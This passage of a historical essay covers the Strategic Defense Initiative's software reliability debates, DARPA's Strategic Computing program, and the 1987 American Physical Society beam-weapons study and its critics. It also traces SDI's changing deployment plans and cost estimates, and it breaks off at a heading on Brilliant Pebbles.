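SDIO's contractors had started from an ideal in which every weapon had all the relevant information about the battle. They had designed the sensors and weapons first and treated battle management as an addition that would cost less than 5 percent of the total. The panel proposed a structure more like an army's chain of command. Small groups of satellites would fight their own part of the battle, send brief summaries upward and receive general orders. During the boost phase, each satellite could choose targets using only its own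 sensors. Some satellites would fire at the same missile, but in the panel's preliminary simulations this took only about 20 percent more shots than perfect coordination.

A decentralized design would have simpler software, and an error in one group would not spread to the others. Engineers could also test one group and infer how the whole defense would perform. The panel compared this to how the United States judges its nuclear missiles. If a missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can assume a similar rate for the whole force, because one missile's failure does not normally cause another's. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* also argued for decentralization and compared a centralized communication network to Christmas lights wired in series, which all go out together. SDIO later adopted a decentralized design in Brilliant Pebbles, a plan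 for small interceptors that could operate on their own.

The panel's answer to the problem of size and complexity is good, but it is much weaker against a clever enemy. If ten groups each have a 10 percent chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. But if there is a 10 percent chance that the Soviet Union has a decoy that fools every group, the chance that all ten fail is at least 10 percent. Using different suppliers and programs, as the panel recommended, protects against a programming mistake that only one team makes, but not against a wrong idea about Soviet decoys that every team shares.

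The 20 percent figure also applied only to the boost phase. The panel wanted to keep some coordination in midcourse, so that no single area would face more warheads than its terminal defenses could handle. It admitted that this coordination would be hard to test directly and SDIO would have to rely on simulation. The Office of Technology Assessment later noted that the analysis behind the 20 percent figure was not available. It added that groups that share less information have to do more work themselves, such as tracking more objects and telling decoys from warheads.

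The two sides were also judging different promises. Parnas asked whether software could support Reagan's plan to shield the population, while the panel expected early deployments to provide only a partial defense. Software too unreliable for the shield could still be good enough for a partial defense.

### The 1988 judgment on first use

Congress had asked the Office of Technology Assessment whether SDI's software requirements were feasible. The Office's advisers included both Parnas and Charles Seitz, a leading member of the Eastport panel. It found "a significant probability", one large enough to take seriously, that the defense would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. It defined catastrophic failure as performing at 10 percent or less of the expected level, so a defense designed to destroy 10,000 warheads would fail catastrophically if it destroyed only 1,000.

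The Office did not attach a number to this judgment. It thought nobody had a good way to measure how dependable such software would be, so it looked at what large, dependable systems had in common. The long-distance telephone network, which SDI's supporters liked to cite, had been used heavily for decades. Its traffic was predictable, and its engineers could take a faulty switching center out of service and route calls around it. Even so, engineers at AT&T Bell Laboratories told Congress that new telephone software had about one error per thousand lines when it entered the network, despite extensive testing. At that rate, a program of 10 million lines would start with about 10,000 errors. Many might be harmless, but SDI would have no period of ordinary use in which to find the others.

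The Office also worried that the defense might never pass its peacetime tests. Each new Soviet countermeasure could force a change in the software, so the Soviet Union would partly control how fast the software had to change. Changes introduce errors, and in old and complex programs they eventually introduce more errors than they remove.

SDIO replied that its software problems were manageable and that the armed forces had deployed other systems, such as the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship defense, without testing them completely. The Minuteman comparison is weak because the missile is aimed at silos and cities, which are not designed to deceive it. Aegis is a better comparison because it also has to react automatically within seconds, but it handles far fewer objects in a much smaller space than SDI would have.

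SDIO's spending did not match its confidence. It counted about $276 million for battle management, including contracts it expected to sign soon. About $78 million of this was for simulations and the technology to run them, while only $2.5 million was for new software-engineering methods and $3.1 million was for systems that keep working after a failure. *Strategic Defense Initiative Organization software testing initiative*, a report on a plan to improve testing, also found a gap between the testing the defense would need and the technology its planners expected to have.

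The Office did not conclude that unreliable software would make SDI worthless. Because the Soviet Union could not be certain that the defense would fail, a future government seeking deterrence might reasonably accept software that had passed every available peacetime test, even though the United States could not be certain that the defense would work. This is a technical reason to think that a defense could influence a rival even if its owner could not show that it worked.

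### Strategic Computing

While Parnas was writing, another part of the Pentagon was funding artificial intelligence, the technology he dismissed. In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, started the Strategic Computing program, which was separate from SDI. It ran until 1993 and cost about $1 billion. Jacky's *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, an introduction to critical articles from 1985 to 1987, describes the program's purpose as applying artificial intelligence and other speculative technologies to weapons.

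DARPA planned to build faster chips and parallel computers, use them to improve machine vision, speech recognition and expert reasoning, and then combine these abilities in military systems. Each step depended on progress in the one before it. DARPA chose three main demonstrations: a vehicle that could drive itself cross-country, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

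The components did better than the complete systems. The program advanced parallel computing and speech recognition, and Navy staff used some of its planning software. The experimental vehicle could follow roads slowly at a test site but was far from ready for the battlefield, and DARPA ended the project in the late 1980s. The pilot's assistant did not become standard equipment in fighters. By the early 1990s, DARPA had shifted its emphasis from machine intelligence to high-performance computing. The Eastport panel had already mentioned Strategic Computing only as a source of faster hardware.

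People often cite DARPA's program as a warning about military AI, and AGI skeptics still do, because the agency scheduled discoveries that nobody yet knew how to make. The program is better evidence against DARPA's 1983 dates than against its goals, since cars now drive themselves on public roads and computers transcribe speech well, mostly thanks to learning methods that were not central to the plan.

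### What the AI of 2026 changes

Parnas's forecast covered the years to 2005, and nothing in that period clearly contradicted it. As of late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading laboratories and produce very large machine-checked proofs, so several of his reasons no longer hold.

Parnas's view of automatic programming has held up least well. Programmers now describe a result in ordinary language and receive working code, which is a much larger change than a new programming language would be. He was also wrong, in the long run, that AI had no general technique to offer, since the same models can write software, prove theorems and analyze data. The size of SDI's software and the number of its parts would be less of an obstacle today, because AI systems can write, review and revise far more code than human teams could in 1985.

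Machine-checked proofs also weaken Parnas's case against verification. He distrusted long proofs that only the author had read. A proof-checking program checks every step, so the length of a proof matters much less. Engineers could hope to prove that large parts of a battle-management program never miss a deadline under a stated load, or keep working after the loss of any ten satellites.

Parnas's argument still applies to the conditions that such proofs assume. A proof might show that the software identifies every decoy that cools faster than a warhead. The attacker can then build a decoy that cools at the same rate, and the defense will fail even though the proof is correct. Unlike a mathematician, who can state a theorem exactly before proving it, a missile defender has to make assumptions about what an enemy will do, and the enemy has every reason to make them false. AI could help the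 defender imagine more kinds of attack, but it could also help the attacker.

The lack of a realistic trial also remains a problem. AI can run many more simulated battles and search them for weaknesses, but it cannot supply the missing data on Soviet decoys or on how sensors perform during a series of nuclear explosions. An AI system might find and repair an error during the battle, which Parnas thought impossible, but the repaired program would be untested. If the defense used a modern AI model, his complaint about rule-based programs would apply again, because nobody can fully predict when such a model will fail.

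Parnas was too pessimistic about whether anyone could write the software, but he still has a strong case that nobody could know it would work. His argument applies to an AI system that has to work the first time, against an enemy who has prepared for it, but not to AI in general. Millions of people use AI systems every day, and developers can see many of the failures and correct them, much as telephone engineers did.

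## 1987: the physicists' assessment of beam weapons

In April 1987 the American Physical Society, the country's largest organization of physicists, published a study comparing the directed-energy weapons (lasers and particle beams) in American laboratories with those a missile defense would need. Physicists could measure the power of a laser, whereas nobody had a good way to measure how dependable SDI's software would be. Directed-energy weapons had raised hopes for a population shield because light travels 1,000 kilometers in about three thousandths of a second, so a powerful enough laser could strike many missiles during the boost phase.

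### Who did the study, and what they left out

The Society's governing Council authorized the study in November 1983, eight months after Reagan's speech. The Pentagon encouraged it, and DeLauer wrote that an independent study could help in "coalescing scientific opinion in fulfillment of the President's aims" (Lubkin 1987, *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*).

Two laser physicists led the group. Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard had shared the 1981 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Kumar Patel of AT&T Bell Laboratories had invented the carbon dioxide laser. Of the other 13 members, seven came from universities and six from West Point or military and national laboratories. Several had worked on SDI research. The Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation each gave $200,000, and the Society paid the rest. The group took no federal money.

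The members received secret briefings from SDIO, the weapons laboratories and contractors. They were therefore much better informed than most outside critics of the X-ray laser, who could not see the data. George Pake of Xerox, who chaired a separate review committee, wrote that the group knew of no secret information that would overturn its basic conclusions.

In return for this access, the group had to let the government clear the text. The group submitted it in September 1986, and in December SDIO judged about half of it to be classified. The members rewrote the disputed passages, often replacing them with their own calculations or references to published work. They rejected a censored version in March 1987 and got some of the cut material restored through negotiation. The Society released the study on April 23. Patel counted 21 months from the start of the work to its release, so the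 security review took almost a third of the time. Pake thought the cuts were tiny overall, but the study could not describe in detail some of the ways an attacker might respond.

The group studied whether lasers and particle beams could destroy missiles soon after launch and tell warheads from decoys in midcourse. It did not fully review kinetic interceptors, which destroy a target by colliding with it. It also left out costs, battle-management software, arms control and strategic stability. The study therefore could not show whether SDI was a wise policy, or whether a defense without beam weapons would work.

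### From a hole in a missile to the power of a laser

The group worked backward from the target. In outline, the method has four steps:

1. Estimate how much energy it takes to disable a missile.
2. Decide how far away the missile will be and how much time the weapon has.
3. Calculate how much the beam will spread and weaken on the way. This gives the power and the size of mirror that the weapon needs.
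4. Compare the result with what somebody has already built and tested.

The method needs a target that people can state in numbers, which is harder to do for AGI than for a laser.

Beams spread because light is a wave. Even a perfect laser beam widens with distance, by an amount that depends on the wavelength of the light and the width of the mirror that sends it out. Physicists call this diffraction. The radius of the smallest possible spot on the target is roughly

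radius = 1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ mirror diameter.

Take a chemical laser with a power of 200 kilowatts, the best figure in the study's original summary. Its wavelength is 2.8 micrometers, or 2.8 millionths of a meter. Suppose that it has a 4-meter mirror and fires at a missile 1,000 kilometers away:

1.22 × 0.0000028 m × 1,000,000 m ÷ 4 m ≈ 0.85 m.

A circle of that radius has an area of about 23,000 square centimeters. If all 200,000 watts were spread evenly over it, each square centimeter would receive about 9 watts. That is roughly 65 times as strong as sunlight in space, but it would destroy a missile only very slowly.

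Estimates of the energy needed to burn through a missile's skin varied. A 1987 article in *Physics and Society*, a newsletter of the Society's members, put it at 10 to 20 kilojoules per square centimeter. The physicist Amnon Yariv, a member of the study group, used 30 kilowatts per square centimeter for one second, or 30 kilojoules per square centimeter (Yariv, in *Star Wars Technology*). In *Constellation Sizing for Modest Directed Energy Platforms*, Canavan and Hammond (1988) used 20 kilojoules for a missile with protective shielding and said their calculation matched the study's conditions.

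To deliver 20 kilojoules per square centimeter, the 200-kilowatt laser would have to stay on the same spot for about 38 minutes, while the engines of a Soviet SS-18 burned for five minutes.

A 20-megawatt laser is 100 times as powerful as a 200-kilowatt one, so the intensity rises to about 870 watts per square centimeter and the time needed to destroy a missile falls to 23 seconds. The beam is almost four times as intense at the center of the spot as it is on average, so a hole might open there in about six seconds. But at that rate one laser would destroy only about 30 missiles in three minutes, even if it could switch targets instantly, and Yariv put the Soviet force at about 1,400.

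A bigger mirror focuses the beam on a smaller spot. With a 10-meter mirror, the same 20-megawatt beam would cover less than a sixth of the area and could burn through a missile at the center of the spot in about one second. Canavan and Hammond calculated that ten such lasers could destroy 1,000 missiles launched together, if the missiles were vulnerable for 100 seconds. Most of the laser satellites would be elsewhere in their orbits at the time, so the defense would need 50 to 100 of them. No one had built a 20-megawatt laser or put a 10-meter mirror in space.

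### How large the gaps were

The group looked at several ways to make a beam. In a chemical laser, gases such as hydrogen and fluorine react and release energy as infrared light. An excimer laser uses electricity to form short-lived molecules that give off pulses of ultraviolet light. A free-electron laser sends fast electrons through a row of magnets that make them wiggle and emit light. A neutral particle beam consists of fast hydrogen atoms. It has to be neutral because the Earth's magnetic field would bend a beam of charged particles.

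Ground-based lasers would also need adaptive optics, which correct for blurring by the air. Small pistons called actuators bend a flexible mirror, which distorts the outgoing beam to cancel the air's distortion.

Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis, in *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*, gave these figures for what laboratories had demonstrated by the time of the study and what a missile defense would require:

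| Technology | Demonstrated | Required | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride and deuterium fluoride (HF/DF) chemical lasers | Over 200 kilowatts (later corrected to over 1 megawatt) | About 20 megawatts | At least 100-fold (later corrected to 20-fold) |
| Atomic iodine lasers | 5 kilowatts | At least 500 megawatts, judging by the stated shortfall | At least 100,000-fold |
| Excimer lasers | About 10 kilojoules in a pulse | At least 100 megajoules | At least 10,000-fold |
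| Free-electron lasers, at a wavelength of 1 micrometer | Peak power of about 1 megawatt | Average power of at least 1 gigawatt, with peaks of 100 to 1,000 gigawatts | 100,000-fold to 1,000,000-fold in peak power |
| Neutral particle beams | Several hundred million electron volts, but with too weak a current | Similar energy with a current above 100 milliamperes | About 100-fold in current |
| Electron beams guided by a laser | 95 meters of travel | Over 1,000 kilometers to destroy boosters | About 10,000-fold in distance |
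| Adaptive optics | Fewer than 100 actuators, at low power | More than 10,000 actuators, at high power | At least 100-fold |

Chemical lasers were the closest to the performance they needed, but their long wavelengths require large mirrors, and the hydrogen fluoride type would have to go into orbit because air absorbs its light. Free-electron and excimer lasers looked more attractive to the group because they could work at shorter wavelengths and from the ground, but they were much further from the performance they needed.

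Some of the shortfalls were scientific as well as quantitative. For example, high-power free-electron lasers at short wavelengths depended on effects that physicists had worked out in theory but not yet confirmed by experiment. The group thought that a technology needing improvements of several orders of magnitude would probably also need new discoveries and inventions, which nobody can schedule.

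### Why the gaps compound

A working weapon needs all of these improvements together, and progress on one part can make another part harder to build. The group gave the example of a 1-gigawatt beam reflecting off a mirror with an area of 100 square centimeters. Each square centimeter has to handle 10 megawatts. Even if the mirror absorbs only one ten-thousandth of the light, it takes in a kilowatt per square centimeter and needs cooling. If the laser's power increases tenfold, so does the heat that must be removed from the mirror.

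A strong beam heats the air it passes through, and the warm air spreads the beam, an effect called thermal blooming. Experiments on a mountain in Maui had corrected for ordinary turbulence, but at power levels too low to cause blooming, so they did not show that the same equipment would work with a weapon's more powerful beam.

Clouds can block a ground-based laser, so the defense would need lasers at several sites. Bloembergen and colleagues calculated that five widely separated sites would give a 99.7 percent chance that at least one had clear weather, and seven would give 99.97 percent. These figures imply that clouds would block a typical site about 31 percent of the time. The country would therefore have to build five to seven ground-based lasers for each one it needed in battle.

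The odds are also lower because all the advances must succeed together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon needs five advances and each has a 70 percent chance of arriving within a decade. If the chances are independent, the chance of getting all five in that time is only 17 percent. The true figure would probably be higher, because money and good engineers help several projects at once, but still well below 70 percent.

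Early failures would spread to the later layers too. The group estimated that Soviet missiles could release half a million or more warheads and decoys. If the boost-phase defense destroyed 80 percent of the missiles, 100,000 objects would still enter midcourse. The group expected the defense to fail suddenly, rather than get slightly worse, once the midcourse sensors and computers had more objects than they could track.

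### Why an attacker may need smaller advances

The Soviet Union could counter beam weapons by attacking the satellites that carried them. A satellite follows a known orbit, so an attacker has days to aim at it, while the defense has only minutes to hit a missile. A satellite's mirrors and sensors are also more delicate than rocket casings. Yariv compared deploying the satellites to buying a Cadillac and parking it in a high-crime area every night for ten years. He thought destroying them would be at least a thousand times easier than using them to destroy missiles.

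A laser that fails as a missile defense may still be a good anti-satellite weapon. If the United States and the Soviet Union both pursue beam weapons and neither gets a working missile defense, each may still be able to shoot down the other's satellites. The physicists called the survival of space-based equipment "highly questionable" and thought it would be especially vulnerable during deployment, when only part of the defense would be in place to protect it.

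The attacker could also change the missiles. Yariv estimated that spinning a missile as it climbs, so that the laser cannot heat one spot, would raise the required power about threefold. Cutting the burn time from five minutes to one would raise it about fivefold. Together, the two changes would raise it about 15-fold. They would cost money and take years, but rocket engineers already knew how to attempt them.

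### What the group concluded

In its main finding, the group estimated that even in the best circumstances, "a decade or more of intensive research" would be needed before anyone could make an informed decision about whether beam weapons could be effective and survive an attack. Development and deployment would take longer still. The group did not expect beam weapons to form a substantial part of a missile defense before 2000.

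The group wrote that there was too little information to decide whether the necessary improvements could be achieved. At the press conference, Patel explained that the members had not said whether it would work because "we don't know what 'it' is and what 'works' means". Petras Avizonis, a member from the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, told a newspaper that the group had found no basic law of science that ruled out beam weapons. Yariv called the group neither for nor against SDI. He hoped to see an effective defense one day, but feared that political pressure for quick results would commit the country to technologies that were certain to fail.

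The estimate of a decade has weaker support than the measurements, because nobody can calculate how long it will take to make a laser 100 times better. Avizonis himself thought a single figure was too general, since some components were much more mature than others and the group had not examined the timing of each one in detail.

### The dispute over the numbers

The most detailed criticism came from Gregory Canavan, a physicist at Los Alamos, and Lowell Wood of Livermore, who had briefed the CIA on the X-ray laser. They presented it to a committee of House Republicans in May 1987. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization reprinted their testimony, along with its own reply and the American Physical Society's press releases, in *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987). In November, Physics Today printed a point-by-point exchange, *Debate on APS Directed-Energy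 Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987).

Canavan was right about the first number in the summary. The summary gave the power of the best chemical lasers as just over 200 kilowatts, but a later chapter recorded more than 1 megawatt. Bloembergen and Patel admitted the mistake, blamed it on changes in SDIO's classification requirements during the security review, and corrected it in the version published in Reviews of Modern Physics in July. The correction reduced the shortfall in power from 100-fold to 20-fold. In the worked example, using a 1-megawatt laser reduced the time needed from 38 minutes to less than eight. Bloembergen and Patel added that the record-holding design could not be made much more powerful, so engineers would have to start again with a different one.

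The correction made less difference to the weapon than to the laser, because a weapon also needs a large mirror. A weapon's brightness is the laser's power times the mirror's area, divided by the square of the wavelength. In 1988, Canavan and John Hammond, who ran SDIO's office for beam weapons, calculated that the country's best chemical laser, joined to a mirror like the Hubble Space Telescope's, would be about two orders of magnitude less bright than the 20-megawatt weapon with a 10-meter mirror. The critics' own figures therefore gave roughly the hundredfold gap that the group had first reported, although in brightness instead of power. Canavan and Hammond also wrote that scaling up the necessary technologies together "could require much of a decade".

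They proposed starting instead with a smaller weapon, a 5-megawatt laser with a 4-meter mirror. It would be only about a twentieth as bright, but they argued that it could work against the missiles the Soviet Union already had. If a missile is a tenth as hard to burn through and stays vulnerable ten times as long, a laser with a hundredth of the brightness is enough. On those assumptions, 40 to 50 small satellites could be useful.

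The advantage disappears if the Soviet Union builds better missiles. Canavan and Hammond calculated that stopping 100 hardened, fast-burning missiles would take 80 of the small satellites or 8 of the large ones, and that stopping 1,000 would take 690 small ones or 45 large ones. Bloembergen and Patel had based their requirements on the missiles the Soviet Union might have by the time the defense was ready, which is the better test for a defense that has to last. Canavan had a reasonable case for a limited first deployment, but Reagan had described something different.

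The two sides also disagreed about how much electricity a free-electron laser would need. The group said 1 gigawatt. Canavan calculated that a 4-megawatt laser with a 4-meter mirror would be enough, because visible light has a much shorter wavelength than the infrared light of a chemical laser and so spreads less. At 40 percent efficiency, it would draw 10 megawatts of electricity, a hundredth of the group's figure.

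Bloembergen and Patel replied that Canavan was describing a laser in orbit, while they were describing one on the ground. Light from the ground would have to pass through the air, travel to a relay mirror 36,000 kilometers up, and come back down to a "fighting mirror" that aimed it at the missile. They had also assumed that one large laser would supply all the fighting mirrors. Canavan wanted about 50 smaller ones, but 50 lasers of 4 megawatts total 200 megawatts. The longer path makes the beam's spot on the missile larger and raises the power requirement at least fivefold, which brings the total back to 1 gigawatt.

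The reply explains most of the discrepancy, but the choice of one large laser was still open to challenge. SDIO told a House committee in September that there was no basis for assuming a single laser would have to engage every missile. According to Bloembergen and Patel, SDIO's own system designers had already rejected using many small ground-based lasers, and nobody had shown the group a detailed design for such a system. Each laser would need a relay mirror and several backup sites in case of cloud.

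A similar disagreement about the size of the spot explains the figures for excimer lasers. These destroy a missile with a sudden blow instead of slow heating, and both sides accepted that the blow takes about 5 kilojoules per square centimeter. Canavan used a spot with a radius of 10 centimeters:

5 kJ/cm² × π × (10 cm)² ≈ 1.6 megajoules.

Both sides also assumed that three-quarters of the energy would be lost on the way, so the laser would have to produce about 6 megajoules, compared with the 100 the group had given.

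Canavan had taken the 10-centimeter radius from the study, but Bloembergen and Patel said it was the smallest spot that makes a laboratory test valid, not the smallest a weapon could achieve. They expected a real beam to make a spot of between 30 centimeters and 1 meter after passing through the air and reflecting off several mirrors. A radius of 40 centimeters requires 25 megajoules on the target and 100 megajoules from the laser. Nobody had sent such a beam through such a system, so neither side could prove its figure. Even if Canavan was right, the best excimer laser produced only about a six-hundredth of the required energy.

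Canavan made a stronger case on the electrical power for satellites. The group wrote in its summary that each platform would need 100 to 700 kilowatts for its ordinary equipment alone, and so would need a nuclear reactor. SDIO estimated 50 kilowatts, and the group later gave a figure of about 100. It still preferred reactors because large solar panels would be easy to hit and radiation would damage them over the years.

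The summary gave 1 gigawatt as the power needed to fire a particle-beam weapon. Wood and Canavan had calculated 30 megawatts by multiplying a current of 0.1 amperes by 100 million volts and allowing for losses. Bloembergen and Patel later gave a central figure of 200 megawatts, within a range of 100 to 1,000, and Canavan accepted that a more energetic beam could need 80 megawatts. This narrowed the gap between the two sides' figures from a factor of more than 30 to less than three.

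### Could the Soviet Union adapt its missiles?

Wood and Canavan also argued that the group had made Soviet countermeasures look too easy. A protective coat makes a missile heavier, so it has to carry fewer warheads. Canavan estimated that a fully shielded missile would keep only 30 to 50 percent of its warheads. Bloembergen and Patel assumed a coat half as thick and calculated 60 to 70 percent. By either estimate, a shielded missile would lose at least 30 percent of its warheads. Wood and Canavan concluded that a credible defense would reduce the Soviet threat even before being used.

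They also ridiculed the idea of spinning missiles. They agreed that spinning would force the defense to use a laser two or three times as bright, close to Yariv's figure, but denied that the Soviet Union could modify existing missiles to spin once per second. Bloembergen and Patel thought this would depend on the design.

On fast-burning rockets, the critics usefully pointed out that if the bus carrying the warheads releases its load too low, air resistance reveals which objects are decoys. Wood and Canavan calculated that the bus would have to wait until it was about 90 miles up. Particle beams can reach down to about 70 miles, so they would have around 12 seconds to attack a bus that was still fully loaded. Lasers that can penetrate the air would have 100 to 150 seconds to attack the rocket or the bus, however quickly the engines burned.

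Bloembergen and Patel said there was no longer any disagreement on this subject. A fast-burning rocket would still hurt the defense, because a cold bus is harder to find and track than a burning booster, but the missile would still be vulnerable after its engines stopped.

### Were the errors biased?

Frederick Seitz, a former president of the Society who then chaired SDI's science advisory committee, told the House Republicans that the errors always made a defense look harder than it was. He also compared the Society's publishing standards to the decline of German physics journals under the Nazis. Wood and Canavan offered a milder explanation, that physicists who expect missile defense to be very difficult may not recheck a calculation that confirms it.

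This is a plausible way for bias to enter an honest study, and the main corrections did go in the direction the critics said. The same danger applied to Wood and Canavan, whose laboratories were developing the weapons. Bloembergen and Patel answered that the members had reached unanimous conclusions despite widely different political views, and that many physicists thought those conclusions too optimistic. Robert Park, who ran the Society's Washington office, pointed out that the only technical challenge had come from two SDI scientists (Park (1987), in *The APS Report Weathers Its Critics*). That is some evidence that few physicists shared the objections, but it does not show that the objections were wrong, and one of them had exposed a real mistake.

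Some of the criticism was careless. A letter writer in The Wall Street Journal accused the group of wildly overstating the price of space mirrors. According to Bloembergen and Patel, the writer had mistaken the $1.2 billion cost of the whole Hubble telescope for the cost of its mirror, which cost about $5 million to make. The group had made no cost estimates. Canavan still cited the letter in the debate as evidence of enormous errors.

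### SDIO's reply and the missing interceptors

SDIO praised the technical chapters and planned to use them as a benchmark for its own progress. It called the conclusions "subjective and unduly pessimistic" about whether the technology could be ready for a decision on full-scale development in the 1990s. It also objected, fairly, that the chapters contained no analysis to support the estimate of a decade.

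Some of SDIO's allies objected to the same estimate for the opposite reason. Wood and Canavan said that a decade did not surprise people in the field. Holmes (1987) said in a Heritage Foundation paper, *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed*, that SDI scientists had long expected some beam weapons to take at least ten years. The Fletcher team had also expected the hardest problems to take ten to twenty years. The group's timetable was therefore close to what many of SDI's supporters already believed and was hard to reconcile only with the more hopeful official dates.

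SDIO also objected that the study was a "snapshot-in-time" and that the technology had since advanced. It reported that free-electron lasers now worked in visible light and that their electron sources had become 100 times as bright. A new ion source for particle beams ran continuously and produced 50 percent more current than the weapon required. This was progress on problems the group had listed, but it did not close the main gaps. SDIO did not report a free-electron laser with close to the required average power. It had accelerated the full particle beam to 5 million electron volts and called the rest "a modest extrapolation", but the group's requirement was a few hundred million, at least 40 times as much. Other accelerators had reached such energies, but only with much weaker beams.

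Louis Marquet, SDIO's deputy for technology, made a stronger argument from the long-term trend. He told a meeting of physicists in January 1987 that the brightness of beam weapons had risen about tenfold every two to three years since the early 1970s, as Physics and Society reported. At that rate, a 100-fold gap would close in four to six years and a 10,000-fold gap in eight to twelve, so the group's estimate of a decade looks too long for chemical lasers and about right for excimer lasers. But the trend would have to continue, and it covers only brightness. Before relying on the weapon, a government would also need to know whether it could find its targets, work in orbit and survive an attack.

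Holmes called the study "basically good physics" as far as it went. The Heritage paper's main objection was that the group had ignored kinetic interceptors, which SDIO hoped to deploy first, in the 1990s. Pake acknowledged that SDIO had shifted its emphasis toward interceptors during the study. Because the study covered lasers, Holmes was right that it did not weaken the case for interceptors, though it did not strengthen it either. In August, *Space guns will not shield US from missiles, defense lab says* (Kaplan, 1987) reported that a defense laboratory had also judged interceptors unfavorably.

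Holmes was less fair in saying that the group had not seriously analyzed Soviet countermeasures and had no basis for doubting that satellites would survive. The study had a chapter on how Soviet missiles might change and another on survivability. It would have covered countermeasures more fully if security reviewers had not removed some details.

### The Council's separate statement

On April 24, the day after the study came out, the Society's Council adopted a statement on SDI that summarized the group's findings and went beyond them. The Council said that even a very small share of warheads getting through would cause unprecedented suffering. It thought that an effective, reliable and survivable defense was probably "decades, if ever" away, and that building prototypes too early could waste enormous amounts of money and talent. It concluded that SDI should not be a controlling factor in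 security planning or arms control, and that there should be "no early commitment to the deployment of SDI components".

The Council described its statement as separate from the study and broader, but the two were easy to confuse because the Council's president announced the statement in a press release that also cited the study. Gwynne observed in *Physicists Question SDI Weapons* that people almost inevitably interpreted every action connected with such a report in political terms. SDIO objected that the statement exceeded the scope of the study group's work and that several members of the group had not had a chance to comment on it. Wood and Canavan added that the Council had condemned early deployment without studying the interceptors that the government would deploy first.

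These objections have some merit. The group had said that the evidence could not yet show whether beam weapons would work, which gives some support to the Council's warning against deploying them early, but much less to "decades, if ever" as a forecast for every kind of defense. The Council's advice also depended on political judgments about arms control and how much protection would be worth having. Someone who wanted only to make a Soviet attack less certain to succeed could accept every measurement in the study and still reject that advice.

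## 1984 to 2026: missed dates, changing designs and costs

When the American Physical Society released its study of beam weapons in April 1987, SDIO had already stopped planning to deploy them first. Weinberger and Abrahamson had decided to begin with kinetic interceptors, and Reagan approved the outline in December 1986. Baucom (2004) explains in *The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles* that beam weapons were immature and would have cost far too much for a defense that officials wanted soon. Baucom was the missile-defense program's official historian, so he had good access to the people involved and probably some sympathy for them.

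SDIO's first stage, Phase I, was meant to make a Soviet attack less likely to succeed. Later phases with lasers and particle beams would lead toward the population shield. Six years after Reagan's speech, Conahan (1989) told a House subcommittee in *GAO's Views on SDIO's Phase I Cost Estimate* that SDIO had neither fully defined the later phases nor estimated their cost.

### The official plans

GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993) supplies most of the dates and costs in the table below. "FY1988 dollars" use fiscal year 1988 prices, while "then-year dollars" include the inflation that planners expect before the government spends the money. The same plan could cost $69 billion in FY1988 dollars and $89 billion in then-year dollars.

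| Plan | Promised date | Official cost estimate | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984: research program | Decision on development in the early 1990s | None for a deployed defense | SDIO moved on to Phase I in 1987 | GAO |
| June 1987: Phase I, with interceptors in large satellites | Presidential decision by summer 1993 | $75.6 billion to $145.7 billion (FY1988 dollars) | SDIO shrank and redesigned it in 1988 | Conahan |
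| October 1988: smaller Phase I | Presidential decision by summer 1993 | $69.1 billion (FY1988 dollars), or about $89 billion (then-year) | SDIO replaced the space-based interceptor in 1990 | Conahan |
| February 1989: Abrahamson's proposal for Brilliant Pebbles | First deployment within five years | Less than $25 billion | Never deployed | Baucom |
| 1990: Phase I with Brilliant Pebbles | Presidential decision in 1993 | $55.3 billion (FY1988 dollars) | President George H. W. Bush changed the goal in January 1991 | GAO |
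| 1991: Global Protection Against Limited Strikes (GPALS) | Deployment by the end of the century | $41 billion (FY1988 dollars), or $57 billion (then-year) | Congress kept Brilliant Pebbles out of the first deployment, and the Clinton administration changed the priorities in 1993 | GAO |
| Late 1991: Missile Defense Act, with one ground-based site | Fiscal year 1996, or as soon as the technology allowed | None in the act | Congress removed the date in 1992 | Baucom |
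| 1993: one site at Grand Forks, North Dakota | 2004 | $21.8 billion, plus $12.5 billion for five more sites | Never built there, though interceptors went into Alaska in 2004 | GAO |

SDIO missed even its early deadlines, which were only for a decision. From 1987 to 1991, the estimated cost of the next planned deployment fell from as much as $145.7 billion to $41 billion in constant dollars, but the goal also narrowed from defending against a massive Soviet attack to defending against a limited strike.

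### How Phase I became so much cheaper

Early cost estimates for weapons usually rise as engineers work out the details. The high estimate for Phase I instead fell by $76.6 billion in 16 months. About two-thirds of the drop came from the space-based interceptors, which were to ride in large carrier satellites, about ten to a carrier. Their estimated cost fell from $69.3 billion to $17.7 billion, and Conahan gave three reasons for this:

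- SDIO halved the number of carriers and interceptors, which saved $18.8 billion. It said that better interceptors could do the same job with fewer.
- It simplified the carriers, planned for one contractor instead of two, and dropped the tests in space and some of the flight tests. These changes saved $18.7 billion.
- It used a different cost model, which saved $14.1 billion.

A cost model predicts the price of a new system from the prices of old ones, using characteristics such as weight. The 1987 model drew on satellites built one at a time, largely by hand. The 1988 model assumed large advances in technology and mass production. The $14.1 billion was therefore a saving SDIO hoped to make, and it could disappear if the factories did not improve as planned.

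The Army cut $700 million from the estimated price of a sensor by treating it as a missile instead of a satellite, reasoning that it would start on the ground and spend only a short time in space. Another $500 million of the original estimate had been an arithmetic error. In 1987 SDIO also counted on a new rocket to cut launch costs from $3,000 a pound to $300, but by October 1988 it was clear the rocket would not be ready in time.

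SDIO had some reason to lower its figure, since it had deliberately left future manufacturing improvements out of the 1987 estimate, but it lowered the figure too much. In May 1990 GAO reported that the lower figure understated the cost by $2.1 billion because of errors and by at least another $5 billion because of optimistic assumptions, which would put the total above $76 billion.

SDIO planned to spend one year and $12 million defining a satellite to track warheads in midcourse. GAO told Congress in 1991 that the work had taken three years, cost $65 million, and ended with another study of midcourse sensors.

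### Brilliant Pebbles

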